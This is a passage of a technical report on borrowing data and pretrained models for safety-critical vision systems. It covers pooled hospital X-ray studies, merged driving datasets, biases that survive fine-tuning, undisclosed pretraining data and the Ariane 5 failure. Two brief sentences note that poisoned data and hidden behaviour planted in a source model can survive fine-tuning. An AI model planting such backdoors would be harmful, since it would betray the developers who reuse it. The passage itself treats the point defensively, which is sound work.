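A classifier trained to tell source records from domain records gives an estimated minimum for the penalty, as it did for the difference between two datasets. If the classifier is of the same kind as the model and has an accuracy of *A*, the estimate is 2*A* − 1. When the accuracy is close to 100%, the upper limit on the model's error is close to 1 and therefore uninformative, but the model may still do well. *λ* is harder to estimate because that takes many labelled records from the domain, and a team that had them would have less need to borrow data.

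Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on both datasets, with weight *α* on the error in the target data and 1 − *α* on the error in the source data. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − *α*)(½*d* + *λ*). Borrowed records reduce the uncertainty of a small sample, but they can add a bias of up to this size, which collecting more of them does not remove. In an example based on classifying product reviews, the bound is lowest with target data alone once there are about 3,130 target records. In experiments on Amazon reviews, training on target data alone also worked best once there was enough of it. The formula gives no usable threshold for a modern neural network, which is far more complex, but it explains why a borrowed dataset that helps a team with few records of its own can hurt a team with many.

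### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real case much like the invented example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained one network on the Mount Sinai images, one on the NIH images and one on both, and measured the AUC of each on images from patients not in the training data.

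| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The pooled model achieved an AUC of 0.931, but ranking the images by hospital alone gives 0.861. Within each hospital system, the pooled model did about as well as the model trained only on that system's images.

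The pooled model had the highest score on Indiana's images, which were not in any training set. This is some evidence that variety helped, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Zech and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.931 on the pooled test data to 0.815 in Indiana. Much of that drop may have occurred because the pooled score was inflated, so it does not show that pooling made the model worse in Indiana.

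To test the cause, they built five training pools, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every pool, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The increase on the pooled images is clear, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

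Another network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem.

Data from a single hospital can also come from more than one source. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient scans and 32.8% of the emergency scans. The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only when they inspected the images afterwards.

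Mount Sinai also used a looser labeling rule than NIH or Indiana, counting an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients.

### How often a second hospital hurts

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how common such losses are. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained a model on one collection, then added a second, which gave 108 comparisons. The test images came from both collections and fell into four groups: images with and without the condition from each hospital. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

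Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though half of the test groups came from the added hospital. When the researchers cut the pool to the size of the original dataset, the share rose to 51%. The extra records had therefore partly offset the harm from the change in composition.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed from their hospital and fell for the others, which is expected if the model had learned to recognise the hospital. Losses also tended to be larger when the condition was rarer in the added collection. This is consistent with the model using the hospital as a shortcut, but it could also happen if the model became less likely to predict disease at either hospital. Reducing the difference in disease rates usually helped, but training on the pooled data still wasn't always better than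 training on data from a single hospital.

The effect also depended on the condition. Adding data from a second hospital nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart, but it rarely helped with pneumonia and often made detection worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so recognising the hospital helps the model more. The models were weak on both conditions, with a median accuracy on the worst group of 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart.

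### Merged COVID-19 collections

*COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* describes a larger merged dataset, with 87,231 patients from 19 countries, 59,961 of them with COVID-19. It reports a specificity of 96.9% in telling COVID-19 from other lung infections. Sensitivity for recent variants was above 98% in cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn for testing and trains on the rest.

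The collection combines CT scans with X-rays, which a network can easily tell apart. If COVID-19 was more common among the patients with CT scans, or in the images from certain hospitals, a model could get part of its score by recognising the type of image or its source. Cross-validation would not expose this if every fold had the same mixture of image types and sources. The paper reports stable results across regions, which is reassuring, but a region can contain many hospitals and both types of image.

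Testing on hospitals and scanners absent from training would be more informative. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, studied generalisation across both centres and models of X-ray device. The distinction matters because one hospital can have several kinds of machine, as at Mount Sinai.

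### Choosing which hospital to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) asked whether another hospital's data improve a model for one particular hospital, which is closer to the question a designer faces. They used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing.

The effect of adding data varied by hospital. Adding the records of hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each pair of hospitals apart and used its scores to measure how different the two hospitals were. They also compared several pools of data for hospital 199.

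| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own records | 0.842 |
| Own records and the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Own records and a mixture from all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| Own records and the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The measure is useful for deciding what to try first, but it predicts the change in AUC only weakly. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation was −0.30, so the measure accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict the change. The type of model also mattered. For hospital 443, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved a neural network.

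The overall AUC also doesn't show how accuracy changes for different patient groups within a hospital. When Shen and colleagues added data from the three most similar hospitals to hospital 199's, the AUC rose, but accuracy for the worst-off patient group fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 58% to 83%. Some of these groups were very small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a team that looked only at the AUC would not have known to check for these changes.

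### Merged driving datasets

Driving datasets differ in their sensors, label rules and objects. In *Uni3D*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained a LiDAR detector on Waymo and nuScenes, separately and together. Before merging the datasets, they cut both to the same range of distances and gave them a common set of labels. The scores are average precision out of 100.

| Test data | Trained on that dataset alone | Trained on both, merged directly | Trained on both, with corrections |
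|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo vehicles | 75.1 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Waymo pedestrians | 75.2 | 60.4 | 75.5 |
| nuScenes cars | 53.6 | 51.4 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes pedestrians | 22.5 | 15.0 | 30.1 |

Merging the datasets directly worsened every result in the table. The corrections set zero height at ground level in both datasets, normalised the network's internal features separately for each dataset, and gave each its own output layers. An added module picked out features that both datasets could share. With these changes, pooling improved detection considerably on nuScenes but barely affected it on Waymo.

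Which dataset's score falls more after pooling can depend on the detector. When Zhang and colleagues merged Waymo with KITTI, the German dataset, one detector's score fell only slightly on Waymo vehicles, from 75.1 to 74.4, but dropped from 80.9 to 32.1 on KITTI cars. A different detector's score fell more on Waymo, from 75.0 to 50.7, than on KITTI, where it fell from 83.2 to 68.4. A team therefore cannot assume that a pool that worked for another team's model will work for its own.

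Camera datasets have a similar problem. *CoIn3D* (2026) pools nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft, whose cameras have different lenses and mounting positions. When the images are resized to a common width of 704 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres away is about 45 pixels across in front-camera images from Waymo and 33 in those from nuScenes. A model that had learned to judge distance from width on nuScenes would place the Waymo car about 22 metres away.

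Training on a direct mix of the nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo datasets raised the nuScenes score only from 25.5 to 26.7 out of 100. Adding both information about each camera's geometry and training views rendered from other camera positions raised it to 35.8. The gains on Lyft and Waymo followed the same pattern. These additions changed both the model and the training images, so the improvement does not come from pooling alone.

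Merging datasets can also fail to help in pretraining. *Self-Supervised Pre-training with Combined Datasets for 3D Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that simply mixing three driving datasets brought no real improvement on later tasks and made some results worse, until the method accounted for which dataset each scene came from.

### When pooling helps

Pooling helps most clearly when the added data supply something the team lacks and the labelling rules match. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, pooled LiDAR scans from a robotaxi and a self-driving bus. The scanners were mounted in different places on the two vehicles, but both datasets came from Japan and followed the same labelling rules. Pooling raised the average score from 58.6 to 63.3 on the robotaxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the bus. The robotaxi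 results were less consistent across object types.

| Object | Robotaxi data alone | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Trucks | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| Buses | 49.7 | 66.4 |
| Bicycles | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Pedestrians | 67.6 | 65.5 |

Most of the gain came from buses and bicycles, while pedestrian detection got slightly worse. Further training on the robotaxi data raised the average to 64.7 but left the pedestrian score at 65.0. If the component is mainly meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians, the team may prefer the model with the lower average.

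Another reason to pool data is having only a small dataset of one's own. Zhang and colleagues trained on different fractions of nuScenes, with and without KITTI, and measured the score for nuScenes cars.

| Share of nuScenes used | nuScenes alone | With KITTI and the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 51.8 |
| 10% | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| 100% | 53.6 | 59.3 |

Adding KITTI turned a useless detector into a working one when there was almost no local data, but raised the score by only about 6 points when the full dataset was used. Some of the smaller gains may come from the changes to the network rather than from KITTI. The pattern still fits the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which borrowed data become less useful as a team collects more of its own.

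Evidence from aviation also supports this. Chigot and colleagues' runway detector did better on real daytime photographs after they added synthetic images to its 1,000 real training images. All the images were used for the same task, finding a runway.

*Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistent improvements from joint training on five very different driving datasets. Each dataset trains only the outputs it has labels for, so a missing label in one dataset does not teach the model that the object is absent. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a model trained on three LiDAR datasets was slightly less accurate on each of them than a model trained on that dataset alone, but more accurate than a model trained only on one of the others. Training on nuScenes and Waymo together also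 gave clearly better results on unfamiliar data from KITTI than training on a single dataset, but other pairs of datasets brought modest gains or almost none.

That trade-off may be worthwhile for a developer who expects to encounter new sensors, but it is less attractive when the ODD specifies one sensor and the team already has plenty of data from it. A pool can also match the ODD better than any of its sources. For example, the ODD may include both noon and dusk flights, while one collection contains only noon flights and another only dusk flights. The team should still check that the label is about equally common in the two collections, because otherwise the model can use the time of day as a shortcut to predict the label.

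### Training with and without each source

The studies above used different test sets because they addressed different questions. A designer needs to know how each data source affects performance inside the ODD, so every comparison must use the same in-domain test set. The team first removes any test images and near-copies of them from the training pool. It then trains one model on its own data, one on the whole pool, and, for each borrowed source, one on the pool without that source.

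In an invented example, the drone team has its own daytime and dusk images and borrows data from sources A and B. The table shows the percentage of people in the in-domain test images that each model finds. Each condition has the same number of people.

| Training data | Day, below 10 metres | Day, 10 to 20 metres | Dusk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own images only | 92 | 81 | 90 | 87.7 |
| Own images, A and B | 94 | 90 | 84 | 89.3 |
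| Without A | 93 | 82 | 91 | 88.7 |
| Without B | 94 | 90 | 83 | 89.0 |

Training on the full pool gives the best average result, but a worse result at dusk than training on the team's own images alone. Removing A restores the dusk result and loses the improvement at 10 to 20 metres, so A is responsible for both the decline and the improvement. B makes little difference. The team should also count false alarms in each condition, since a detector can find more people just by reporting more detections.

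Before acting on the dusk result, the team has to consider how many test images it is based on. Suppose there are 100 dusk images with one person in each, and the two models give different results on ten of them. The model trained on the team's own images is right on eight and the pooled model on two. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. With 400 images and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 8, and one at least that uneven would happen less than 0.1% of the time. These figures assume independent images, so a hundred frames from two flights would be much weaker evidence.

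Training is partly random because it starts from random weights and takes the records in random order. The team should therefore repeat every run several times and check whether the difference between two pools is larger than the difference between repeats. Shen and colleagues repeated each experiment 25 times with different splits of the data and trained more than 28,000 models in all. That many runs would be impractical for a large detector, but even three or four repeats would show whether a one-point gain exceeds the random variation.

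A further training run can separate the effects of the pool's size and composition. The team trains the model on a random sample of the pool that is the same size as its own dataset, as Compton and colleagues did. If the model performs worse with this sample than with the team's own data, but better with the full pool, the borrowed records help only because there are many of them. Collecting a modest number of extra records inside the ODD might then help more.

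Removing one source at a time can miss sources that depend on each other. If sources A and B contain the same useful altitudes, removing either will change little, but removing both will make the model worse. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) frames the problem as a search for the combination of outside sources that gives the best accuracy for a chosen group of patients. Four outside sources give 16 combinations, and training a model on each may be feasible, but ten sources give 1,024.

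A source's effect can also depend on what the team adds to it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data does not necessarily neutralise poisoned data, which someone has corrupted to make a model misbehave.

If the team trains 16 models on different combinations and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will overstate how well the model works, because some of its advantage will be luck. The team should therefore split its in-domain test data in two before the first run, keeping all frames from a flight in the same half. It can use one half to compare the pools and the other to measure the model it chooses.

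## What a pretrained model carries into the new system

A team that has pooled several datasets can see what one of them contributed by leaving it out and training again. The team can rarely do this with a pretrained model, because it usually has the weights but not the images used to train the model. It therefore needs to know which effects of the earlier training remain after it adapts the model, and which ones its own data can correct.

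### What fine-tuning changes

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, adapted networks pretrained on ImageNet to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. ImageNet has roughly a million photographs in 1,000 categories, so the networks ended in a layer with 1,000 outputs. The researchers replaced that layer with one that had five outputs, one for each grade of disease. The other layers started from their pretrained weights, and training then adjusted the whole network.

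Alternatively, developers can freeze all the old layers and train only the new one. A network described as "frozen" can still change, however. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) froze the weights but let the network keep updating the running averages it uses to rescale its features. A team's records should therefore state exactly what it froze.

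A pretrained model often comes with a fixed way of preparing its input. For example, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) resized its images to 224 by 224 pixels and adjusted them to ImageNet's average pixel values. If a team resized images from the second version of LARD this way, a 45-metre-wide runway 6,000 metres away would shrink from about 7 pixels wide to 1.5, and fine-tuning could not restore the lost detail.

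Raghu and colleagues measured how much each layer's features changed during training. In ResNet-50, a standard network with about 24 million weights, the earliest layers changed least. They also changed least when the network started from random weights, so a layer that hardly changes does not necessarily hold useful features from the old data. A network less than a tenth of that size changed more and lost some of its pretrained edge-detecting filters.

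The useful inherited features were mostly in the earliest layers. When the researchers copied only some of the pretrained weights into ResNet-50, the first layer gave the largest gain in training speed. Artificial edge filters in that layer worked just as well as the pretrained weights.

When trained on 10,000 retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 93.3% starting from random weights and 94.8% starting from pretrained ones. Random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones reached 94.4%, so most of the gain came from starting with weights of a suitable size rather than from pretrained features.

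### Why old weights can persist

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the new images produce an error signal for it. Consider a simple model that multiplies each feature in *x* by a weight in *w*, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function *σ*. The label *y* is 1 for a runway and 0 for anything else. Salman and colleagues give the gradient for one image, which determines the training step:

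∇ℓ(*w*) = (*σ*(*w* · *x*) − *y*) *x*

If a feature is zero in an image, its part of the gradient is also zero, so if it is zero in every fine-tuning image, its weight never changes.

Suppose a model has one feature for runway markings and another for snow. Pretraining gave the snow feature a weight of 2, and fine-tuning only on images without snow leaves that weight unchanged. If a motorway without snow gets a total score of −1, its predicted probability of being a runway is 27%. The same motorway in snow gets a score of 1, which raises the probability to 73%. A test set without snow cannot reveal this increase.

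Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove the general result for this kind of model. If the loss has a minimum and the training steps are a suitable size, fine-tuning ends with the weights:

*ŵ* = *w*\* + *w*⊥

The first part, *w*\*, depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second, *w*⊥, is the part of the starting weights at right angles to every fine-tuning input, and fine-tuning does not change it. A dataset with fewer examples than features always leaves such a part. With 512 features and 300 images, for example, at least 212 independent directions stay unchanged.

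The result is exact only for this simple model. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually reduce the snow weight. In a deep network, different conditions also share weights, so fine-tuning on clear images can improve or worsen the network's response to snow.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Salman and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks. A network trained on ImageNet tends to label a picture "tennis ball" if it contains a yellow circle, and "chain-link fence" if it contains a chain-like pattern. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither object. When they added the circle or the pattern to the test images, the network's predictions shifted towards particular classes. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift.

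Replacing the output layer removed the "tennis ball" output but not the features that supported it. Features left behind in this way may still affect the remaining outputs, which complicates EASA's expectation that developers deactivate unused functions.

To study a bias they could control, the researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and trained a smaller network, ResNet-18. After fine-tuning it on other datasets, they measured how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

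| Fine-tuning data | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias persists | Bias persists, but is weaker |
| Squares spread evenly across the classes | Some bias persists | Bias disappears |

The number of squares in the original data made no consistent difference to how strongly the bias carried over, so a team cannot assume that a rare association in the original data is harmless. When the researchers trained all the layers, less of the bias carried over in other network designs than in ResNet-18. Hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a source model can also survive fine-tuning.

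Salman and colleagues found similar results with natural features. They pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on a dataset of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women. The network still tended to classify men as old, whether they fine-tuned all the layers or only the last. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, the bias persisted even with a balanced set of men and women.

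Teams should therefore keep a suspect feature in the fine-tuning data rather than remove it. If a team suspects that a pretrained detector associates snow with runways, it needs snowy images both with and without runways, and it may have to train more than the last layer.

### Correcting a bias with new data

Wang and Russakovsky measured how much new data it takes to correct a pretrained network when all its layers can change. They pretrained one network to recognise gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each one on 1,024 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to recognise 11 other attributes. The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags, but no more biased for the other seven attributes.

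With more data, the choice of pretrained network stopped mattering. This took around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to see.

Changing the mix of images used for fine-tuning also reduced bias. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test data. The researchers fine-tuned a publicly available pretrained model on sets in which that proportion varied, and measured bias as the false-alarm rate for women minus the rate for men.

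| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC | Difference in false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A team that cannot collect more images can give more weight to some of the ones it has. Reweighting to 40% reduced the difference from −0.45 to −0.17, while the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

If a team changes the mix of its training data, for example by over-representing rare cases, the data no longer match the distribution in the ODD. The team should record why it changed the mix and keep the in-domain test set at the specified distribution.

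### Missing features and negative transfer

A pretrained model may also lack useful features for conditions that its pretraining data did not include. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with pairs of attributes, such as blond and brown hair, that together made up one class. After fine-tuning on 128 images, networks pretrained on only one attribute of a pair had an AUC on the other attribute that was on average 0.124 lower than that of networks pretrained on that other attribute.

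A few relevant images can make up for such a gap. The researchers fine-tuned two networks to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of images from many parts of the world. Each network had 128 fine-tuning images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs mostly from richer places. The network pretrained on a geographically diverse collection reached 13.1% accuracy, and the one pretrained on ImageNet reached 8.4%. Doubling Dollar Street's share, which took about 13 more of its images, raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%. The extra images helped more than diverse pretraining data did, though none of these accuracies would be good enough for use.

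A pretrained model sometimes performs worse than one trained from scratch, which is called negative transfer. Signs of disease in a medical image may be small red dots or faint white patches, so features learned from ImageNet's pictures of single objects may not help detect them. A distant runway a few pixels wide may present a similar problem.

Raghu and colleagues tested five networks on chest X-rays with and without ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining raised every network's AUC for oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points. It lowered the AUC of four of the five for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), by 1.0 to 2.0 points. They trained each version only three times, so some of the smaller drops may be due to chance. The largest drop, from 88.1% to 86.2%, was well outside the variation between runs. A team that looked only at the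 average over all conditions could miss such a drop.

*Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) likewise describes good results from ImageNet pretraining on colour medical images but less consistent ones on greyscale images.

### What pretraining does well

Pretraining helps most when a team has little data of its own. Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different numbers of retinal photographs.

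| Training images | AUC from random weights | AUC from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% |

Some of the gain at 5,000 images arises because ResNet-50 is large and hard to train on so few images. A smaller network trained from random weights reached 93.6%. In driving, *LargeAD* (2025) also reports the largest benefits from pretraining when only 1% to 10% of the labelled data was available for fine-tuning.

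Pretraining can also make a model more robust, but only to some kinds of distribution shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish shifts that bring in new conditions, such as night scenes for a model fine-tuned on daytime images, from shifts that only change how familiar conditions combine. To compare the two, they used networks trained from scratch to predict accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the original data, then measured how far pretrained models exceeded that prediction.

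Pretrained models did much better than predicted on upside-down images and images with an unfamiliar colour tint. They had almost no advantage when the tint was familiar but no longer went with the same labels, or when the classes became more or less common. The researchers also tested 55 pretrained models, the largest with a billion weights, on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet. None exceeded the prediction by more than 1.8 percentage points, although some did much better than predicted on sketches.

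A team with no dusk images may get a detector that works better at dusk by starting from a pretrained model. But if its fine-tuning data contain a shortcut, such as a camera that recorded only images without runways, a larger pretrained model probably won't stop the detector from learning it, so the team has to fix the data.

A small, carefully made dataset may be enough to stop a pretrained model from relying on a shortcut. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to guess hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and made an edited copy of each with the other hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images included no men. The paired images removed the shortcut, and pretraining supplied the variety that the small set lacked.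 Networks trained from scratch on this kind of data needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy.

### Large general-purpose vision models

More recent models learn from far larger collections of unlabelled images. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learned from 1.7 billion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, put a frozen DINOv3 into three systems that plan a car's path from camera images. They tested the systems on recorded street scenes, using an image generator to change the weather, lighting and image quality while keeping the road layout almost unchanged. On styles not seen in training, the systems' driving scores fell by 5.8% to 10.1% with their original vision networks and by 0.7% to 1.0% with DINOv3.

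The original networks differed from DINOv3 in design and size as well as pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data. The weather changes were also synthetic. A second experiment is more informative about fine-tuning because it used the same smaller DINOv3 model in both rows.

| Training | Ordinary test | Original scenes | Restyled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 frozen | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
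| DINOv3 fine-tuned | 86.8 | 86.4 | 79.9 |

A team choosing by the ordinary test would pick the fine-tuned version, even though it did much worse on the restyled scenes. This also shows a limit of the simple model, which assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the response to new conditions. In a deep network, training all the layers can damage useful features. Freezing layers protects those features, but Salman and colleagues' results show that it also preserves biases. A team may therefore need to try both methods and compare them in each part of the ODD.

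*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that performance in familiar conditions poorly predicted performance in new ones, with correlations of −0.22 for driving agents and −0.50 for tabletop tasks. The vision model's ImageNet accuracy was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.86. But ImageNet accuracy did not predict performance in Raghu and colleagues' medical experiments, so a general benchmark score may be useful for one domain and not for another.

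Medical studies compare pretraining sources more directly. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests frozen DINOv3 models against models pretrained on medical images.

| Task | AUC with DINOv3 | AUC with medical pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest CT scans | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 14 conditions in chest X-rays | 0.787 | 0.777 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.883 |
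| Cancer in lymph-node slides | 0.840 | 0.965 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 learned shapes and structures from Instagram photographs, and that this helps more with anatomy in X-rays and CT scans than with the fine textures of cells. The amount of data also affected the CT comparison, because the medical model was trained on only about 50,000 scans. Larger DINOv3 models were not consistently better. On the lymph-node slides, for example, one of the larger models scored 0.805, below the smallest model's 0.840.

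DINOv3 did even worse at outlining tumours in whole-body PET scans, which show metabolic activity. Its best overlap score was 14.5 out of 100, compared with 62.5 for a network trained for the task. Part of that gap may be because DINOv3 was frozen, while all of the other network's layers were trained.

Pretraining on data from the right domain can be worthwhile even on a small scale. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) found that a chest X-ray model further pretrained on as few as 30,000 images from one medical centre could outperform publicly available models. *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025) found that pretraining on fetal ultrasound scans was worthwhile even with smaller models and less data, and that scaling up pretraining on ordinary photographs did not improve ultrasound results.

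In rail, *CogRail* (2026) fine-tuned general image-and-text models to judge whether objects near the track are a threat. Fine-tuning raised the best model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 51.2% to 68.6%. But the overall score hides a weakness in the category that matters most for safety, as the fine-tuned model recognised only 43% of the threatening movements.

In aviation, Chigot and colleagues started their runway detector from pretrained weights. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) did the same with two detectors and reported near-perfect scores on its runway dataset. Such scores are good evidence for images like those in the dataset, but little evidence of how the inherited features will perform in other parts of an ODD.

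### Why the stage at which data enters matters

A photograph of a dog is outside the ODD of a runway detector, but it may have helped the detector learn to recognise edges. Requiring every pretraining image to lie inside the ODD would exclude nearly all general-purpose models, including some that improve robustness. The team instead has to show that the finished model works inside the ODD.

Fine-tuning data affects the model more directly than pretraining data, because it determines the labels, the class proportions and the errors that the last round of training reduces. A team can justify including some images from outside the ODD, but it has to measure how they affect performance inside the ODD.

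Test images from outside the ODD make the measurement of a model's performance inside it wrong. Suppose a detector finds 70% of runways in images from inside the ODD and 95% in easier images from outside it. If 400 of 1,000 test images come from outside, and each image shows one runway, the detector scores 80%, which overstates its performance inside the ODD by 10 percentage points.

Good results on an in-domain test set can therefore justify using pretraining data from outside the ODD, but only for the conditions that the test set covers. In the invented snow example, the inherited weight does no harm until it snows. If snow is in the ODD, the team needs snowy test images, however well the detector works without snow.

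### When the pretraining data are undisclosed

If the developer of a pretrained model does not disclose its training data, a team cannot check which images fall within the ODD and should treat the whole collection as unknown. This does not necessarily rule out the model, since many of the images would be outside the ODD anyway. More seriously, the team cannot tell which parts of the ODD the training data covered, or whether it contained an association like the one between men and old age.

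It also cannot show that its test images are new to the model. For example, LARD's real test frames come from public YouTube videos, which another developer could have collected for pretraining.

A general description of the pretraining data helps, but it may omit the parameters in the ODD. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a paper on using chest X-ray models on children, describes BioMedCLIP as pretrained on millions of image-text pairs from the scientific literature. If an ODD covers only patients under 10, a developer cannot tell from that description how many of the images show such patients.

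A team can predict some gaps in a pretrained model's training data from how its developers selected that data, even without seeing the images. *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (2025) points out that DINOv2's developers selected web images close to those in ImageNet, so a team using DINOv2 can expect weaker coverage of crowded scenes and small, distant objects.

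The documentation may also describe only the latest stage of training. *DINO-MX* (2025) notes that many medical models start from weights pretrained on natural images. For such a model, a complete list of the medical scans used in training would leave out the photographs it first learned from. Wang and Russakovsky want creators of pretrained models to document the training data and any known biases. A team needs that information for every stage of a model's training.

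## Testing a pretrained model whose training data cannot be inspected

A team that has only a pretrained model and its documentation can compare the documented conditions with its own ODD and then test the model, but the team has to choose its tests without knowing which conditions the pretraining data left out.

### Comparing the documents with the new domain

For each condition in its ODD, the team notes whether the documents include it, exclude it or don't mention it. In an invented example, the drone team finds a person detector documented for altitudes of 5 to 30 metres, in daylight, with the camera pointing straight down. The drone will fly at 5 to 20 metres, by day and at dusk, in dry weather and light rain, with its camera tilted. The documents include the altitudes, exclude dusk and the camera angle, and don't mention rain.

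A team can use this comparison to rule out a model with little effort and to identify which conditions need the most testing. It is also a natural start for the impact assessment that EASA expects when a team reuses a trained model. It cannot show that the model works where the conditions match, because the documents may be wrong or omit a condition that mattered.

### Software that had worked on Ariane 4

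A good record elsewhere can make the comparison seem unnecessary. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). The software did not use machine learning.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, as a side effect of a feature that let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so the two rockets' software stayed the same.

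The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

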